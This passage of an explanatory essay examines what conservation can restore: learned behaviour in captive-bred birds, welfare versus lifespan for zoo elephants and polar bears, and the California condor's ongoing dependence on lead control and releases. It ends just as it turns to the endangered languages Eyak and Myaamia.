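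In November 2024 conservationists released five Hawaiian crows, three males and two females, on Maui, where the hawk doesn't live. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Release Five Hawaiian Crows on Maui* reports that they first assessed how well the birds found food and responded to predators. A pair laid an egg in late 2025, but field staff didn't know what became of it. Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Critically Endangered Crow Is Soaring In Maui Forests* (2026) reported in January that the crows were eating insects and native fruit but still had automatic feeders. By then, two more birds had moved to the aviary at the release site, according to Hawaiʻi DLNR's *TWO ʻALALĀ ADDED TO WILD FLOCK ON MAUI* (2025).

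Nearly two years after the release, the group was adapting to the forest, according to Hawaiʻi Magazine's *Voices of the Forest*. The Maui Forest Bird Recovery Project still lists the species as Extinct in the Wild. The few released crows have feeders and are not yet a self-sustaining population.

### Cranes that followed an aircraft

Since 2001 biologists have been building a new migratory flock of whooping cranes in eastern North America from captive-bred birds. The flock had no adults who knew a route, so pilots in ultralight aircraft led the young cranes on their first journey south. Afterwards the birds flew without the aircraft, alone or in groups.

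In *Social learning of migratory performance*, Mueller, O'Hara and colleagues (2013) analysed eight years of these later flights. Cranes strayed less from a straight path when they travelled with older birds, and seven years of experience improved accuracy by 38 per cent. Genetic relatedness made no difference. Larger groups did no better, which suggests that a group relies on one experienced bird, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Nurture, Not Nature*. Mueller told the magazine, however, that migration is also partly innate. In *Ontogenetic shifts from social to experiential learning drive avian migration timing*, Abrahms, Teitelbaum and colleagues (2021) found that young cranes took their timing from other birds, while mature ones relied mainly on their own experience.

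Whooping cranes can learn a migration route by following an aircraft, but it can't teach them how to raise a chick. Sarah Converse, who worked on the 2013 study, says in the University of Maryland's *Whooping cranes stay the course when they follow a wise old bird* that managers are trying to "restore a culture" and may have to be patient until the birds breed successfully.

### What can come back

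Some behaviour returns without help. Captive zebra finches that started without adult tutors recovered a wild-type song within four generations, according to a review by Crates and colleagues. On Maui, the crows had no wild adults to imitate, but they began practising what Hawaiʻi DLNR's *ʻALALĀ LEARN ON THE FLY IN A MAUI FOREST* (2025) calls "instinctual behaviors". The honeyeaters' wild song had not returned after about 25 years in zoos, although untutored young males in the experiment sang somewhat more like wild birds than earlier zoo males had.

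Other behaviour can return if people have a record of it and a way to teach it. People needed only a destination and an aircraft to teach the cranes to migrate. Wild savannah sparrows have learned songs from loudspeakers, but young honeyeaters needed a live bird. If Taronga had started looking for tutors in 2022, it would have had plenty of recordings but no wild male to demonstrate the song. People reviving a language from documents face a similar difficulty.

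Unrecorded behaviour that doesn't re-emerge by itself is probably gone for good. Researchers don't know where regent honeyeaters go after breeding. If the old flocks had regular routes between flowering trees, which the young learned by following, that knowledge may have vanished with the flocks. Most of the evidence of lost culture in birds concerns song because song is easy to record. The review raises the question of whether the loss of song is a sign that less visible learned behaviour is disappearing too, which nobody can yet answer.

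### When is a new song a loss?

Animal cultures also change in healthy populations. Humpback whales in the South Pacific replaced their entire song within two years after whales from another population brought a new one. The honeyeaters' "traditional" song is fairly recent. Songs recorded in the Blue Mountains between 1986 and 2011 sound more like the Northern Tablelands song, and they are longer and have more syllables than the version the zoos teach, which dates from 2015 to 2019.

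The clipped song is harder to judge. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*, found that among wild males whose song was known, the share singing the clipped version rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2019 and 91 per cent in 2022. Its disadvantage shrank as it spread. The odds that a clipped singer had a mate were about four times higher in 2020–22 than in 2015–19, and the share of mated clipped singers whose partners laid eggs rose from 25 to 62.5 per cent. In the later period, clipped singers found mates about as often as full-song singers had before, but still nested less often. These figures come from only 20 males in the earlier period and 44 in the later.

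If a song counts as lost only when its absence hurts breeding, much of the loss had disappeared by 2022. Females may have come to like the shorter song, or they may have had too few males to be choosy. In their review, Crates and colleagues instead count culture as lost when learned sounds become fewer, simpler or less widely shared as a population shrinks or scatters. The clipped song is a loss by that definition because it leaves out the last three syllables and adds nothing new. The whales' new song is not, because it came from contact with other whales.

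The cranes have changed their migration habits without losing any. Pilots trained some of them to use three wintering areas, and the birds have since found 65 more, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Evolutionary advantage of learning to cope with change* (2017). Older cranes were more likely to shorten their migration, and younger ones began doing the same over time.

Whether a changed behaviour is a loss seems to depend more on what the young can still learn than on whether the new behaviour works. A young crane can follow an elder to an old wintering site or a new one, and a whale that takes up a new song has already heard the old one. By 2022 a young wild honeyeater had no known wild male to learn the full song from, so the disappearance of that song is a loss even if the clipped song attracts just as many mates.

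## Length of life and welfare in zoos: elephants and polar bears

Polar bears live longer in zoos than in the wild, yet most zoo polar bears pace or circle for part of the day. Elephants born in European zoos used to die decades earlier than elephants in a protected Kenyan park, and zoos have since closed some of that gap. A species can therefore be safe in captivity while many of the individual animals do badly.

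### Measuring an animal's welfare

Animals cannot tell us how they feel, so welfare scientists rely on indirect signs. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) lists the usual ones as survival, reproduction, physiology and behaviour. Survival and reproduction are the easiest to study because zoos already record births and deaths. But both are imperfect measures of welfare, because a zoo may stop healthy animals from breeding when it has no room for the young, and an animal in chronic pain can live for a long time.

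The main physiological measure is the level of stress hormones, which can be measured in dung without handling the animal. These hormones also rise during mating and other excitement, so a single high reading means little. *Investigating the adaptive coping mechanisms of rewilded elephants* (2026) compared 11 elephants returned to the wild after years in captivity with elephants that had always lived there. Runwal (2026) reports in *Elephants can relearn how to live wild after years in captivity* that the formerly captive adults behaved much like wild elephants but had higher stress hormones. The difference could be due to a lasting effect of captivity or the strain of settling in a new place.

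In a preference test, an experimenter lets an animal choose between two options, or makes it work for one of them and keeps increasing the effort required. In 2001 the biologist Georgia Mason and two colleagues made farmed mink push weighted doors to reach various extras. The mink worked hardest for a pool, and locking them out of it raised their stress hormones about as much as withholding food did. These tests only rank the options on offer, though, and an animal may choose something that is bad for it.

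### What pacing shows

Stereotypy is repetitive behaviour with no apparent function, such as a bear walking the same loop for an hour or an elephant swaying from foot to foot. Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, estimate that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals show it. In the studies they surveyed that also measured welfare in other ways, about 68 per cent of the situations that caused or increased stereotypy also lowered welfare. If many animals in an enclosure pace, something is probably wrong with the enclosure.

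When individuals within a poor enclosure were compared, however, about 60 per cent of accounts linked an animal's stereotypy with welfare as good as its neighbours' or better. Pacing may provide some of the activity that a cage lacks, and the repetition may be calming. It can also become a habit that outlasts a move to a better enclosure, or come from changes in the brain that make any action hard to stop. An old bear may therefore keep pacing in a good enclosure, and a neighbour that stays quiet may have given up. Mason and Latham advise zoos to treat stereotypy as a warning sign but never as their only measure of welfare.

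The same bear can also have more than one reason for stereotypic behaviour. Miller and Machado (2026), in *Is stereotypic behaviour in polar bears heterogenous in nature?*, watched a male and a female at Brookfield Zoo Chicago for about 200 hours. Both paced mostly where they could look out for keepers, who bring food. The male also walked in circles, but only in the spring breeding season, and mainly near a window through which he could see the female but not reach her. Two bears can't establish a general rule, but a new feeding schedule probably wouldn't have stopped the male's circling.

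### Carnivores that roam

In 2003 Mason and Ros Clubb, then both at Oxford, used data on 33 carnivore species to ask why some cope with captivity much better than others. Species that range widely in the wild paced more and lost more of their infants, while how they hunted seemed to make no difference. Polar bears did worst, and CBS News reported that on average 65 per cent of their infants died and they spent 25 per cent of their time pacing. The study didn't compare infant deaths with those in the wild. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should fundamentally improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

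Kroshko, Clubb and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypic route-tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range sizes*, later added ten years of behavioural studies and excluded species with fewer than five stereotypic animals. Range size still predicted pacing across the remaining 23 species, but it no longer predicted infant deaths.

Range size is not much use to a zoo designer in any case. A typical polar bear enclosure is about a millionth of the species' minimum home range, as Scientific American reported, so one ten times larger would still be only a hundred-thousandth. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, therefore tested 12 traits that might go with a large range, to find out what it is about ranging that matters. The best predictor was the ratio

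d / (2√(πA))

where d is the distance an animal usually travels in a day and A is the area of its annual range. The bottom half is the circumference of a circle of that area, which the researchers use as a cautious estimate of the distance it must cover in a year. An animal that walks 10 km a day in a range of 100 km² scores 0.28, and one that walks as far in a range of 10,000 km² scores 0.03. A low score means that it stays in one small part of its range for a while and then moves on to another. Red foxes score 1.17, wolves 0.08 and giant pandas 0.04.

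Across 19 species, this ratio accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in pacing, or 44 per cent without polar bears. Range size accounted for only 18 per cent, and it had no separate effect once the team controlled for the ratio and excluded polar bears. The ratio also weakly predicted deaths in the first year. Daily travel distance by itself didn't predict pacing, which suggests that running wheels and longer tracks would help little. Bandeli and colleagues think that roaming species may miss deciding when to leave a place and where to go. The animals may equally miss novelty or mental challenge, and a comparison of 19 species can't separate these explanations.

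Polar bears still fare poorly in zoos, according to newer figures. Between 2010 and 2019, 51.7 per cent of cubs born in zoos died before their first birthday, compared with an estimated 45 per cent in the wild, where cubs also face hunger and predators. In published studies, zoo bears that paced did so in a median of 52 per cent of observations, but these studies tend to focus on animals with a problem. Miller and Machado cite a survey of 55 zoo polar bears in which about 85 per cent showed some stereotypy and the average time spent on it was 14 per cent. That survey is probably more representative of zoo bears.

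These bears nevertheless outlive wild ones. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* covers polar bears and three other species. Females of all four now have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. Polar bears survived better in zoos than in the wild even before 1990. Judged by length of life alone, they would count among the zoos' successes.

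### Elephants in European zoos

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) used records of more than 4,500 elephants to compare females in European zoos between 1960 and 2005 with African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and Asian elephants that haul logs for Myanmar's state timber company.

| Females | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in European zoos | 16.9 |
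| African, Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56.0 |
| Asian, born in European zoos | 18.9 |
| Asian, born in captivity in Myanmar | 41.7 |

Many of the zoo-born elephants were still alive and young in 2005, so an average age at death would have made zoos look worse than they were. The researchers used a survival curve instead:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

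Here n is the number of elephants under observation at each age and d is the number that died at that age. A living elephant counts up to its present age and then drops out of n. The median lifespan is the age at which S falls to one half. The method is fair to zoos, but few elephants remain under observation at the older ages, and the data give no upper limit on the median for zoo-born African females.

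Amboseli has two figures because 142 of its females died from spears, bullets or accidents. The higher figure treats each of these deaths as the point where observation stopped, so it estimates how long elephants live when people leave them alone. That is the better benchmark for zoo conditions, since zoos have no poachers. The lower figure includes these deaths, so it describes how long elephants actually lived in one of Africa's best-protected populations.

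African elephant calves survived about as well in zoos as in Amboseli, but adults survived less well. Although zoo conditions for African adults had improved by 2005, their risk of death was still 2.8 times the risk of natural death for Amboseli females. Asian elephants did worse in zoos even as calves. A female's first pregnancy in a zoo had a 42 per cent chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, against 83 per cent in Myanmar, but the zoo figure is based on only 24 births.

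Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier as adults than wild-born ones, which zoos had typically imported at about three years old. Clubb and colleagues infer that the harm happens before birth or in early infancy, and they suspect stress, obesity or both. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo raised its risk of death by about half for four years.

National Geographic's *Wild Elephants Live Longer Than Their Zoo Counterparts* (2008) reported that researchers had called for zoos to stop importing and breeding elephants unless they could guarantee them long, healthy lives. According to Scientific American, zoos' defenders replied that wild elephants face dangers of their own and that survival is only one measure of welfare. In Live Science's *Zoo Elephants Die Very Young*, the geneticist George Amato said that the real threat to both species is habitat loss and ivory poaching. He is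 right, but that threat doesn't explain why zoo elephants were dying young despite veterinary care and regular food.

### Eighteen years later

Zoo elephants now live longer. A study announced by ZSL (2026), the society that runs London Zoo, compared 1960–1992 with 1992–2024 using records of more than 3,000 elephants worldwide. Life expectancy rose by up to 21 per cent for females and 44 per cent for males. In the later period, survival in zoos matched or exceeded that in Amboseli, Samburu (another Kenyan population) and the Myanmar timber camps.

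The charity Born Free disputes what this proves. In its reply to the study, *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis points out that average life expectancy in zoos is still only 30 to 40 years, depending on species and sex. The study also counted deaths caused by humans in its African comparison, and Samburu's elephants survive less well than other wild populations.

Lewis's point about human-caused deaths matters most because it makes 35.9 years the relevant Amboseli figure. Lifespans in zoos have caught up with those in Amboseli when deaths caused by people are included. But African females in zoos still fall at least 16 years short of the 56.0 years for Amboseli elephants that die naturally. One figure is an average and the other a median, but that wouldn't account for so large a gap. Lifespans in zoos have still improved, and because elephants live so long, the benefits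 of recent changes may take decades to show fully.

Calf survival remains a weak point. Lewis notes that, in the study's own figures, fewer Asian calves and African female calves reach their first birthday in zoos than in the comparison populations. Species360, which holds the records, reports in *ZIMS in Research* that first-year survival rose by only 1 per cent for Asian females. One cause of death, a virus, has little to do with enclosure size. *Elephant Endotheliotropic Herpesvirus Impact in the European Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Population* attributes to it about half the deaths of captive-born Asian elephants more than a month old.

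The two sides have partly swapped arguments since 2008. Campaigners now stress that a long life isn't necessarily a good one, and the ZSL researchers agree. Lewis cites a 2021 report commissioned by the British government, which found that 74 per cent of elephants in UK zoos had foot problems and a third showed stereotypy. Adult females lived in groups averaging 2.7, compared with 6 to 60 in the wild.

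### Why most mammals live longer in zoos

Tidière and colleagues compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species and found that 84 per cent lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore. They defined longevity as the age by which 90 per cent of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. Elephants lived longer in the wild, but the team plotted them separately for comparison because their records didn't meet the criteria for the main analysis.

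The benefit was largest for species that breed early and have short lives. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. With a constant annual risk of death m, half of a population is dead after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − m) years. Suppose a small antelope has a 30 per cent risk in the wild, mostly from predators and hunger, and a zoo cuts it to 10 per cent. Its median survival rises from about two years to between six and seven. An elephant with a 2 per cent risk has little to gain from protection. If obesity or foot disease adds one percentage point to that risk, its median survival falls from 34 years to 23, whereas the same increase would shorten the zoo antelope's by less than eight months.

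So zoos can lengthen most animals' lives and still shorten elephants' lives. Polar bears, by contrast, live longer in zoos but also pace, and the two facts should be considered separately. The longevity measure also leaves out deaths in the first year, when zoo polar bears do worst. Because Tidière and colleagues could use only generations in which every animal had died, their results for long-lived species mostly reflect older ways of keeping them.

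Animals that live longer in zoos can also be less healthy there. King penguins live to a median of nearly 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild, but *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026) reports that chemical marks on their DNA suggest faster ageing in zoos. Great apes in zoos also typically outlive wild ones, but many are overweight, according to *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* (2026).

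### Space, company and choice

*Determining Connections between the Daily Lives of Zoo Elephants and Their Welfare* (Meehan, Mench and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a large study of North American zoos. The company elephants kept and their daily management affected several measures of their welfare, while the size of the exhibit had less influence than the researchers had expected. Every exhibit in the study was tiny compared with the range of a wild herd, so this result doesn't show that space is unimportant to elephants. Zoos have replaced hard floors with sand, which reduces foot and joint trouble.

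In the survey of 55 polar bears, those with more enrichment (toys, puzzles and hidden food), more companions or a view out of the enclosure showed less stereotypy. Other studies found that bears paced less when they could go in and out of their off-exhibit rooms. Feeding enrichment reduces carnivores' pacing by about half on average, according to Bandeli and colleagues, who think more choice might work better. Some zoos now link several enclosures so that animals can move between them, but nobody has yet compared the effects of choice, novelty and mental challenge. Some philosophers would still count the keeper's power to lock the door as a loss of freedom, even if the keeper never uses it.

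Official rules mostly regulate elephant keeping rather than forbid it. Zoo associations in Britain, Europe and America have updated their guidelines regularly since 2001, and Britain added requirements for elephants to its national zoo standards in 2012. South Korea's legal minimum is 125 square metres of outdoor space per elephant, about half a tennis court. *Poor living conditions, stress plague elephants in Korean zoos* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a campaign group's survey found elephants there with as little as 100. India's zoo authority went further in 2009 and told zoos to move their elephants to camps and sanctuaries. Courts have been less willing to intervene. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, was not a legal person who could challenge her confinement.

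### The gorilla and the species

The philosopher Dale Jamieson would object even to a well-run zoo. In "Against Zoos" (1985) he argues that captivity takes away an animal's liberty to gather its own food, form its own social groups and behave naturally. This creates a presumption against zoos that only a large benefit could outweigh. He doesn't think amusement is enough, and he argues that education and most useful research don't require keeping animals in zoos.

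He takes preservation more seriously, but argues that few zoos contribute much to it and that breeding programmes produce inbred and unwanted animals. He suggests that species that really need captive breeding could be bred in large reserves away from visitors. He also doubts that confining a few gorillas for life is better than letting their species end, because confining them treats them as mere carriers of genes.

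Some defenders deny that a good zoo wrongs its animals at all. Stephen Bostock, who worked at Glasgow Zoo, argued in *Zoos and Animal Rights* (1993) that good keepers can meet most of an animal's needs, and that wild animals suffer hunger, disease and violent deaths. Others accept some harm to individuals for the sake of the species, as IUCN's guidelines do. A zoo-born elephant would never have existed without the zoo, so it is also hard to say that captivity deprived it of a wild life. But a zoo that breeds a calf into poor conditions still creates a bad life when it could have chosen not to breed.

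The welfare evidence is relevant to how much liberty is worth to an animal. Tidière and colleagues ask whether zoo animals experience an enclosure as a smaller range, a loss of choice or a safe place. For a red fox, it may be mostly a safe place. For a polar bear, Bandeli and colleagues' results give some support to Jamieson's view that confinement itself is the harm, and good food and veterinary care wouldn't make up for that.

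The defenders' argument depends on captivity helping the species. Of 103 European breeding programmes described in *Advancing evidence-informed practice in modern zoos* (2026), 75 per cent list insurance against extinction as a role, but only 28 per cent list releasing animals or restoring wild populations. The Arabian oryx's return to the wild is a strong reason to accept the harm captivity did to its ancestors. That justification doesn't yet apply to zoo elephants. Both species still live in the wild, and when Clubb and colleagues wrote, the zoo populations needed imports to keep up their numbers. The zoo polar bear population isn't self-sustaining either, and no breeding programme can restore the sea ice that wild bears hunt on.

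## A wild bird that needs permanent care: the California condor

Captive breeding returned the California condor to the wild, but the bird still needs people to keep it there. The condor is a vulture with a wingspan of about three metres, and it is the largest land bird in North America. Only 22 were left in 1982. Biologists caught the last wild one in 1987 and began releasing birds bred in zoos in 1992. By 2025 there were 607 condors, 392 of them in the wild, according to ECOticias' *En 1987 no quedaba ningún cóndor de California en libertad* (2026). Graham's *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild* (2026) reports that seven more were released in October 2026 near the border between California and Oregon. Condors feed on dead animals, and lead from bullets still kills so many of California's wild condors that the flocks there would shrink if the releases stopped.

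### The dispute over the last wild birds

For decades most people who studied condors thought the birds needed wilderness and should be left alone. *Biography of a "Feathered Pig"* (Alagona, 2004) traces much of this view to the biologist Carl Koford, who began the first systematic study of the species in the 1930s. Koford objected to plans for captive breeding shortly before he died in 1979, and the conservationist David Brower became their best-known opponent.

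Brower said that a condor was "only 5% bones and blood and feathers" and that the rest was habitat. He compared condors in zoos to feathered pigs. This resembles Rolston's view that a plant is what it is where it is. But young condors, unlike plants, spend years learning from older birds, and Brower and Koford based a second argument on this. In press material from Friends of the Earth (1982), a campaign group he founded, Brower pointed out that condors had used the same roosting tree on the Tejon Ranch for 35 years, and attributed this to tradition. Koford wrote that a condor brought up in captivity could only be "a partial replicate" of a wild one.

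Opponents had practical objections too. A chick had died in 1980 while the recovery team was handling it, and four of 11 captive-bred Andean condors released in a trial were dead within about a year. The ecologist A. Starker Leopold saw no point in raising birds in pens and returning them to an environment that would not support them. Stanford University's *Conservation of the California Condor* records that some activists also feared a successful breeding programme would make it easier to develop the condor's habitat. Friends of the Earth proposed 24 other steps, such as buying land, studying pesticides and banning guns in condor country outside the hunting season.

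A few people preferred extinction to capture. In a 1981 essay, the birder Rich Stallcup asked people to protect the condors' remaining range, leave the birds untouched and let them die with dignity. Heneman's *The condor recovery debate, 30 years later* reprints the essay alongside opposing views, including those of an ornithologist who urged officials to "take the ultimate risk".

The case for capture depended on why the condors were disappearing. Koford's own records from 1936 to 1946 showed that about 45 per cent of the birds he watched were immature, yet the population wasn't growing, so condors were breeding well enough but too many were dying. Later researchers found good nesting sites empty and plenty of dead cattle and deer to eat, so more land would not have solved the problem. Poison killed four of the 16 condors that died between 1982 and 1986. Although that is a small number,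 the poisonings seemed unconnected, which suggested that the danger was widespread.

In January 1982 Friends of the Earth believed that more than 30 condors lived in the wild and were breeding well. Six adults, 40 per cent of the wild flock, died in the winter of 1984–85, leaving only one breeding pair. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group that had long supported captive breeding, sued the government because it wanted a few birds left free to maintain the flock's social structure and protect its habitat. Activists from the Chumash, a Native Californian people, warned that their religion would suffer irreparable damage if no condors lived in the wild. But another important breeding female died of lead poisoning in January 1986, and that spring the government approved the capture of every remaining wild bird.

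The team netted the last wild condor, a seven-year-old male called AC-9, on Easter Sunday 1987. One of the trappers, Pete Bloom, had spent whole days hidden in a pit waiting for condors to land. He felt "like the state executioner", he says in VPM's *The Worst Of Times* (2006), an extract from a book on the condor.

### Who was right

The capture probably saved the species. The wild flock had one breeding pair left and poison still in its food, and it could not have survived another such winter. Condors also bred faster in zoos than opponents had predicted. A pair normally raises one chick every two years, but it often lays another egg if it loses one, so keepers could take the first egg and hatch it themselves. The captive flock grew from 27 birds in 1987 to 52 by 1992.

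Stallcup's alternative was less dignified than it sounded, because lead poisoning can stop a condor from eating and then damage its heart and kidneys. Within weeks of AC-9's capture, Brower was already writing about how to get the captive birds released and protect their habitat.

Brower's claim that habitat was 95 per cent of a condor has another weakness, because ranchers had made much of that habitat. The Tejon Ranch, which he called a "keystone" of the condors' social custom, was a cattle ranch. According to Alagona, by 1900 the remaining condors were living off scraps from cattle operations on private land.

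The argument about learning was stronger. Keepers fed chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult condors, but a puppet couldn't show a young bird where to forage. Nobody can say how much of the old flock's knowledge has been lost, because it was never fully recorded. When AC-9 returned to the wild in 2002, after 15 years in captivity, most of the free condors had never known a wild adult. Even so, they have come to range further and find more of their own food, which Koford's phrase about a partial replicate gave no reason to expect.

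Leopold's objection has held up best. Zoos could breed condors, but the countryside they were released into still contained the poison that had killed earlier condors.

### Lead, traps and blood tests

Condors swallow lead when they eat animals that people have shot or the guts that hunters leave behind. Bullets often break up on impact, and one small fragment can kill a ten-kilogram bird.

In *Lead poisoning and the deceptive recovery of the critically endangered California condor*, Finkelstein, Doak and colleagues (2012) found that 30 per cent of annual blood samples from condors in California contained at least 200 nanograms of lead per millilitre. That much lead blocks more than 60 per cent of the activity of an enzyme the body needs to make haem, which carries oxygen in the blood. Each year about 20 per cent of the free-flying birds reached 450 nanograms per millilitre and needed treatment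 to prevent illness or death. The mix of lead isotopes in the birds' blood pointed to ammunition as the main source.

Using population models, researchers attributed the condor's apparent recovery entirely to intensive management. National Geographic's *Californian condor not extinct yet, but still regularly poisoned by lead* explains that if people scaled back this management while lead was still poisoning the birds, the population would decline rapidly towards extinction again. Without the lead, the condors might survive on their own.

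Staff put out clean carcasses to give the free flocks safe food and to draw them close enough to trap. Once or twice a year they try to trap every bird to take blood, fit or replace transmitters, and vaccinate it. Condors with too much lead may go to a zoo, where vets typically give them a drug that binds to the lead so the body can get rid of it.

Poisoning has since become more common. Bakker, Doak and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach for endangered species*, analysed 27 years of records from California's central and southern flocks. Lead accounted for 62 per cent of deaths with a known cause in the central flock and 44 per cent in the southern one. Leaving out releases, California's condor population is multiplied by 0.971 each year, so it would halve in

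ln(0.5) / ln(0.971) ≈ 24 years.

A flock in Baja California, Mexico, picks up very little lead. Without releases, it would grow by 1.7% a year and double in about 41 years. These figures assume that releases stop but treatment and clean food continue, so California's condors would decline faster if all care stopped. The Mexican figure also doesn't prove that condors there could manage without any care.

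### Two bans and more poisoning

California banned lead ammunition for most hunting in the condor's range in 2008 and for shooting any wildlife statewide in 2019. But the share of sampled condors with lead poisoning rose from 28 to 42 per cent after the ban, according to National Geographic's *California's endangered condors have a surprising new foe* (2026).

Bakker and colleagues conclude that the bans worked but that two other changes hid the benefit. Condors were spending less time near their release sites than in the early years and feeding less often at the clean carcasses, by 52 per cent in the central flock and 85 per cent in the southern flock. People were also shooting more invasive wild pigs. When the researchers accounted for both changes in their analysis of 3,179 blood samples, they found lower lead levels after the bans. In the south, deer hunting even began to help condors,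 apparently because enough hunters were leaving lead-free remains for them to eat.

The explanation involving pigs is less certain. There are no good long-term records of how many pigs landowners kill, so the team used hunters' reports and inferred that unreported culling had increased. The explanation is still plausible, since Chris West, a biologist with the Yurok Tribe, told National Geographic that some people who shoot pigs as pests don't know the ban applies to them.

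The researchers estimate that a central condor now eats about nine contaminated meals a year, compared with four before 2008. A small minority of shooters, using lead through ignorance or cheating, can supply that many. But because the number is so small, modest progress would also make a difference. Campaigners have been talking to hunters and giving out lead-free ammunition, and the team estimates that without this work 1 to 5 per cent fewer condors would survive each 56-day period in the deer season. An improvement of that size is enough to turn a declining population into a stable one.

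### What counts as conservation-reliant

*Recovery of imperiled species under the Endangered Species Act* (Scott, Goble and colleagues, 2005) introduced the term "conservation-reliant" for species that can maintain a self-sustaining wild population only if effective management continues. The threats to such a species must be known and treatable, but likely to recur. Robbins' cinquefoil, a small mountain plant, came off the endangered list on condition that fences and wardens keep protecting it from trampling. Kirtland's warbler needs people to burn pine forest so that young trees replace the old ones.

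The condor doesn't meet this definition of conservation-reliant. Scott and colleagues exclude it by name, because a population that needs regular supplies of captive-bred animals isn't self-sustaining. On their scale of recovery, it is one step above species that exist only in captivity, so it would have to recover further to qualify. Bakker and colleagues use the term more loosely and apply it to the Californian birds. *Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) later described two forms of reliance, one on managing the population itself and one on managing threats to it.

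Long-term dependence is common. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) estimated that 84 per cent of species listed under the US Endangered Species Act are conservation-reliant. According to the 2012 article, the percentage covers only listed species that have recovery plans. The estimate is a judgement about future needs, based on the measures in those plans, so it could change if someone found a permanent remedy for a common threat.

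Direct intervention seems to help species recover from very low numbers. In November 2026 Donal Smith of Monash University and colleagues published a study of 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations had fallen below 50 at some point since 1950. Mongabay reports that 51 received direct intervention, such as predator control or captive breeding. Of these, 31 (61 per cent) reached at least 100 individuals and six died out. Of the 90 that received none, two (2 per cent) reached 100 and 33 (37 per cent) died out.

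The gap is large, but conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, so the researchers can't say how much of it conservation caused. A population of 100 is also far from secure, and many of the recovered species still need intensive management. Recovery was most common where people had both reduced the threat and increased the number of animals. People have done much more to increase the number of condors than to reduce the threat to them.

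### What a law could change

The condor depends on people in three ways. People keep releasing birds to replace those killed by lead, and treating poisoned birds that might otherwise die. They also reduce threats by providing clean carcasses, vaccinating condors and regulating ammunition. Finally, the condor depends on the budgets and goodwill of the governments, zoos, charities and tribes that do this work.

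A change in law could end most of the condors' need for rescue. The pesticide DDT thinned the eggshells of peregrine falcons, and biologists bred and released falcons until the population recovered. According to All About Birds' *The Dilemma of Conservation Reliance*, the falcons needed this help only until the threat abated, after the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Similarly, in a model from *Effectiveness of Action to Reduce Exposure of Free-Ranging California Condors*, the flock in Arizona and Utah is likely to sustain itself without continued veterinary care and regular releases only if programmes to reduce lead work well.

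Lead is harder to control by law than DDT. A government can stop a pesticide at the factory, but California still allows people to buy lead ammunition for target shooting, and its ban on shooting wildlife with lead works only if everyone obeys it. Smith's team found no clear link between recovery and legal protection or other indirect measures used alone. The condor fits that finding, since it had been on the federal endangered list for 20 years when the last wild bird went into a zoo.

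Even with a perfect ban, staff would still have to protect condors from other threats. They vaccinate the birds against West Nile virus, and bird flu killed 21 condors in the Arizona–Utah flock in 2023. The ban would also have to stay in force. California's is the only one of its kind in the country, and in June 2026 the US Senate was considering a bill to limit the federal government's power to ban lead ammunition on some of its land. Under a ban, condors would rely less on vets but more on legislators and hunters. That would still be an improvement, because hunters' habit of using copper bullets costs the recovery programme nothing and doesn't need renewing every year.

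A contract can make a species' dependence on a custodian safer, though no law can remove it entirely. Scott and colleagues propose that before a species leaves the endangered list, the federal wildlife agency should sign an enforceable agreement with a body that has the money and authority to keep managing it. The custodian would then have a duty to continue, but a court couldn't enforce that duty against an organisation that had run out of money. So many species need care that the task could be "logistically, economically, and politically overwhelming", according to the 2010 paper.

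### Wild birds with numbers on their wings

Heneman asks whether people are saving the condor or running "a very large, free-range condor zoo". Every free bird wears a numbered wing tag, and most carry a transmitter. Staff know nearly all the birds individually and look for them almost every day.

The comparison with a zoo goes too far. Free condors decide where to fly, whom to mate with and, increasingly, what to eat, which none of the zoo polar bears could do. In 2026, a pair in northern California laid the region's first condor egg in a century. People handle any one bird only intermittently, perhaps two days a year. But the population as a whole isn't fully wild, because in California its size depends on how many birds people release and treat.

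Living more like a wild condor also makes a bird more likely to die. Condors that often eat the clean carcasses and stay near the release sites have less lead in their blood. Managers could probably keep more condors alive by discouraging them from wandering, but Victoria Bakker, who led the 2026 study on lead, told National Geographic that wandering is "the behavior you want". Condors normally pair for life, so treating the survivors doesn't repair all the damage lead does to the flock. One 29-year-old male, known as Beak Boy, has lost two mates to lead.

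## Recorded languages and spoken languages: Eyak and Myaamia

In his essay in *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), the linguist Michael Krauss asked whether people should mourn the Eyak language of Alaska any less than the California condor. Eyak then had two speakers, both elderly. Many linguists took this set of papers as a call to record languages before their last speakers died. Krauss had been recording Eyak since the 1960s, and he had documented it thoroughly by the time its last first-language speaker, Marie Smith Jones, died in 2008.

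Myaamia, the language of the Miami people, whose homeland centres on Indiana, had no speakers left by the early 1960s. It survived mostly in written records. Yet Miami children are now growing up with Myaamia, while hardly anyone speaks Eyak.

### What documentation produces

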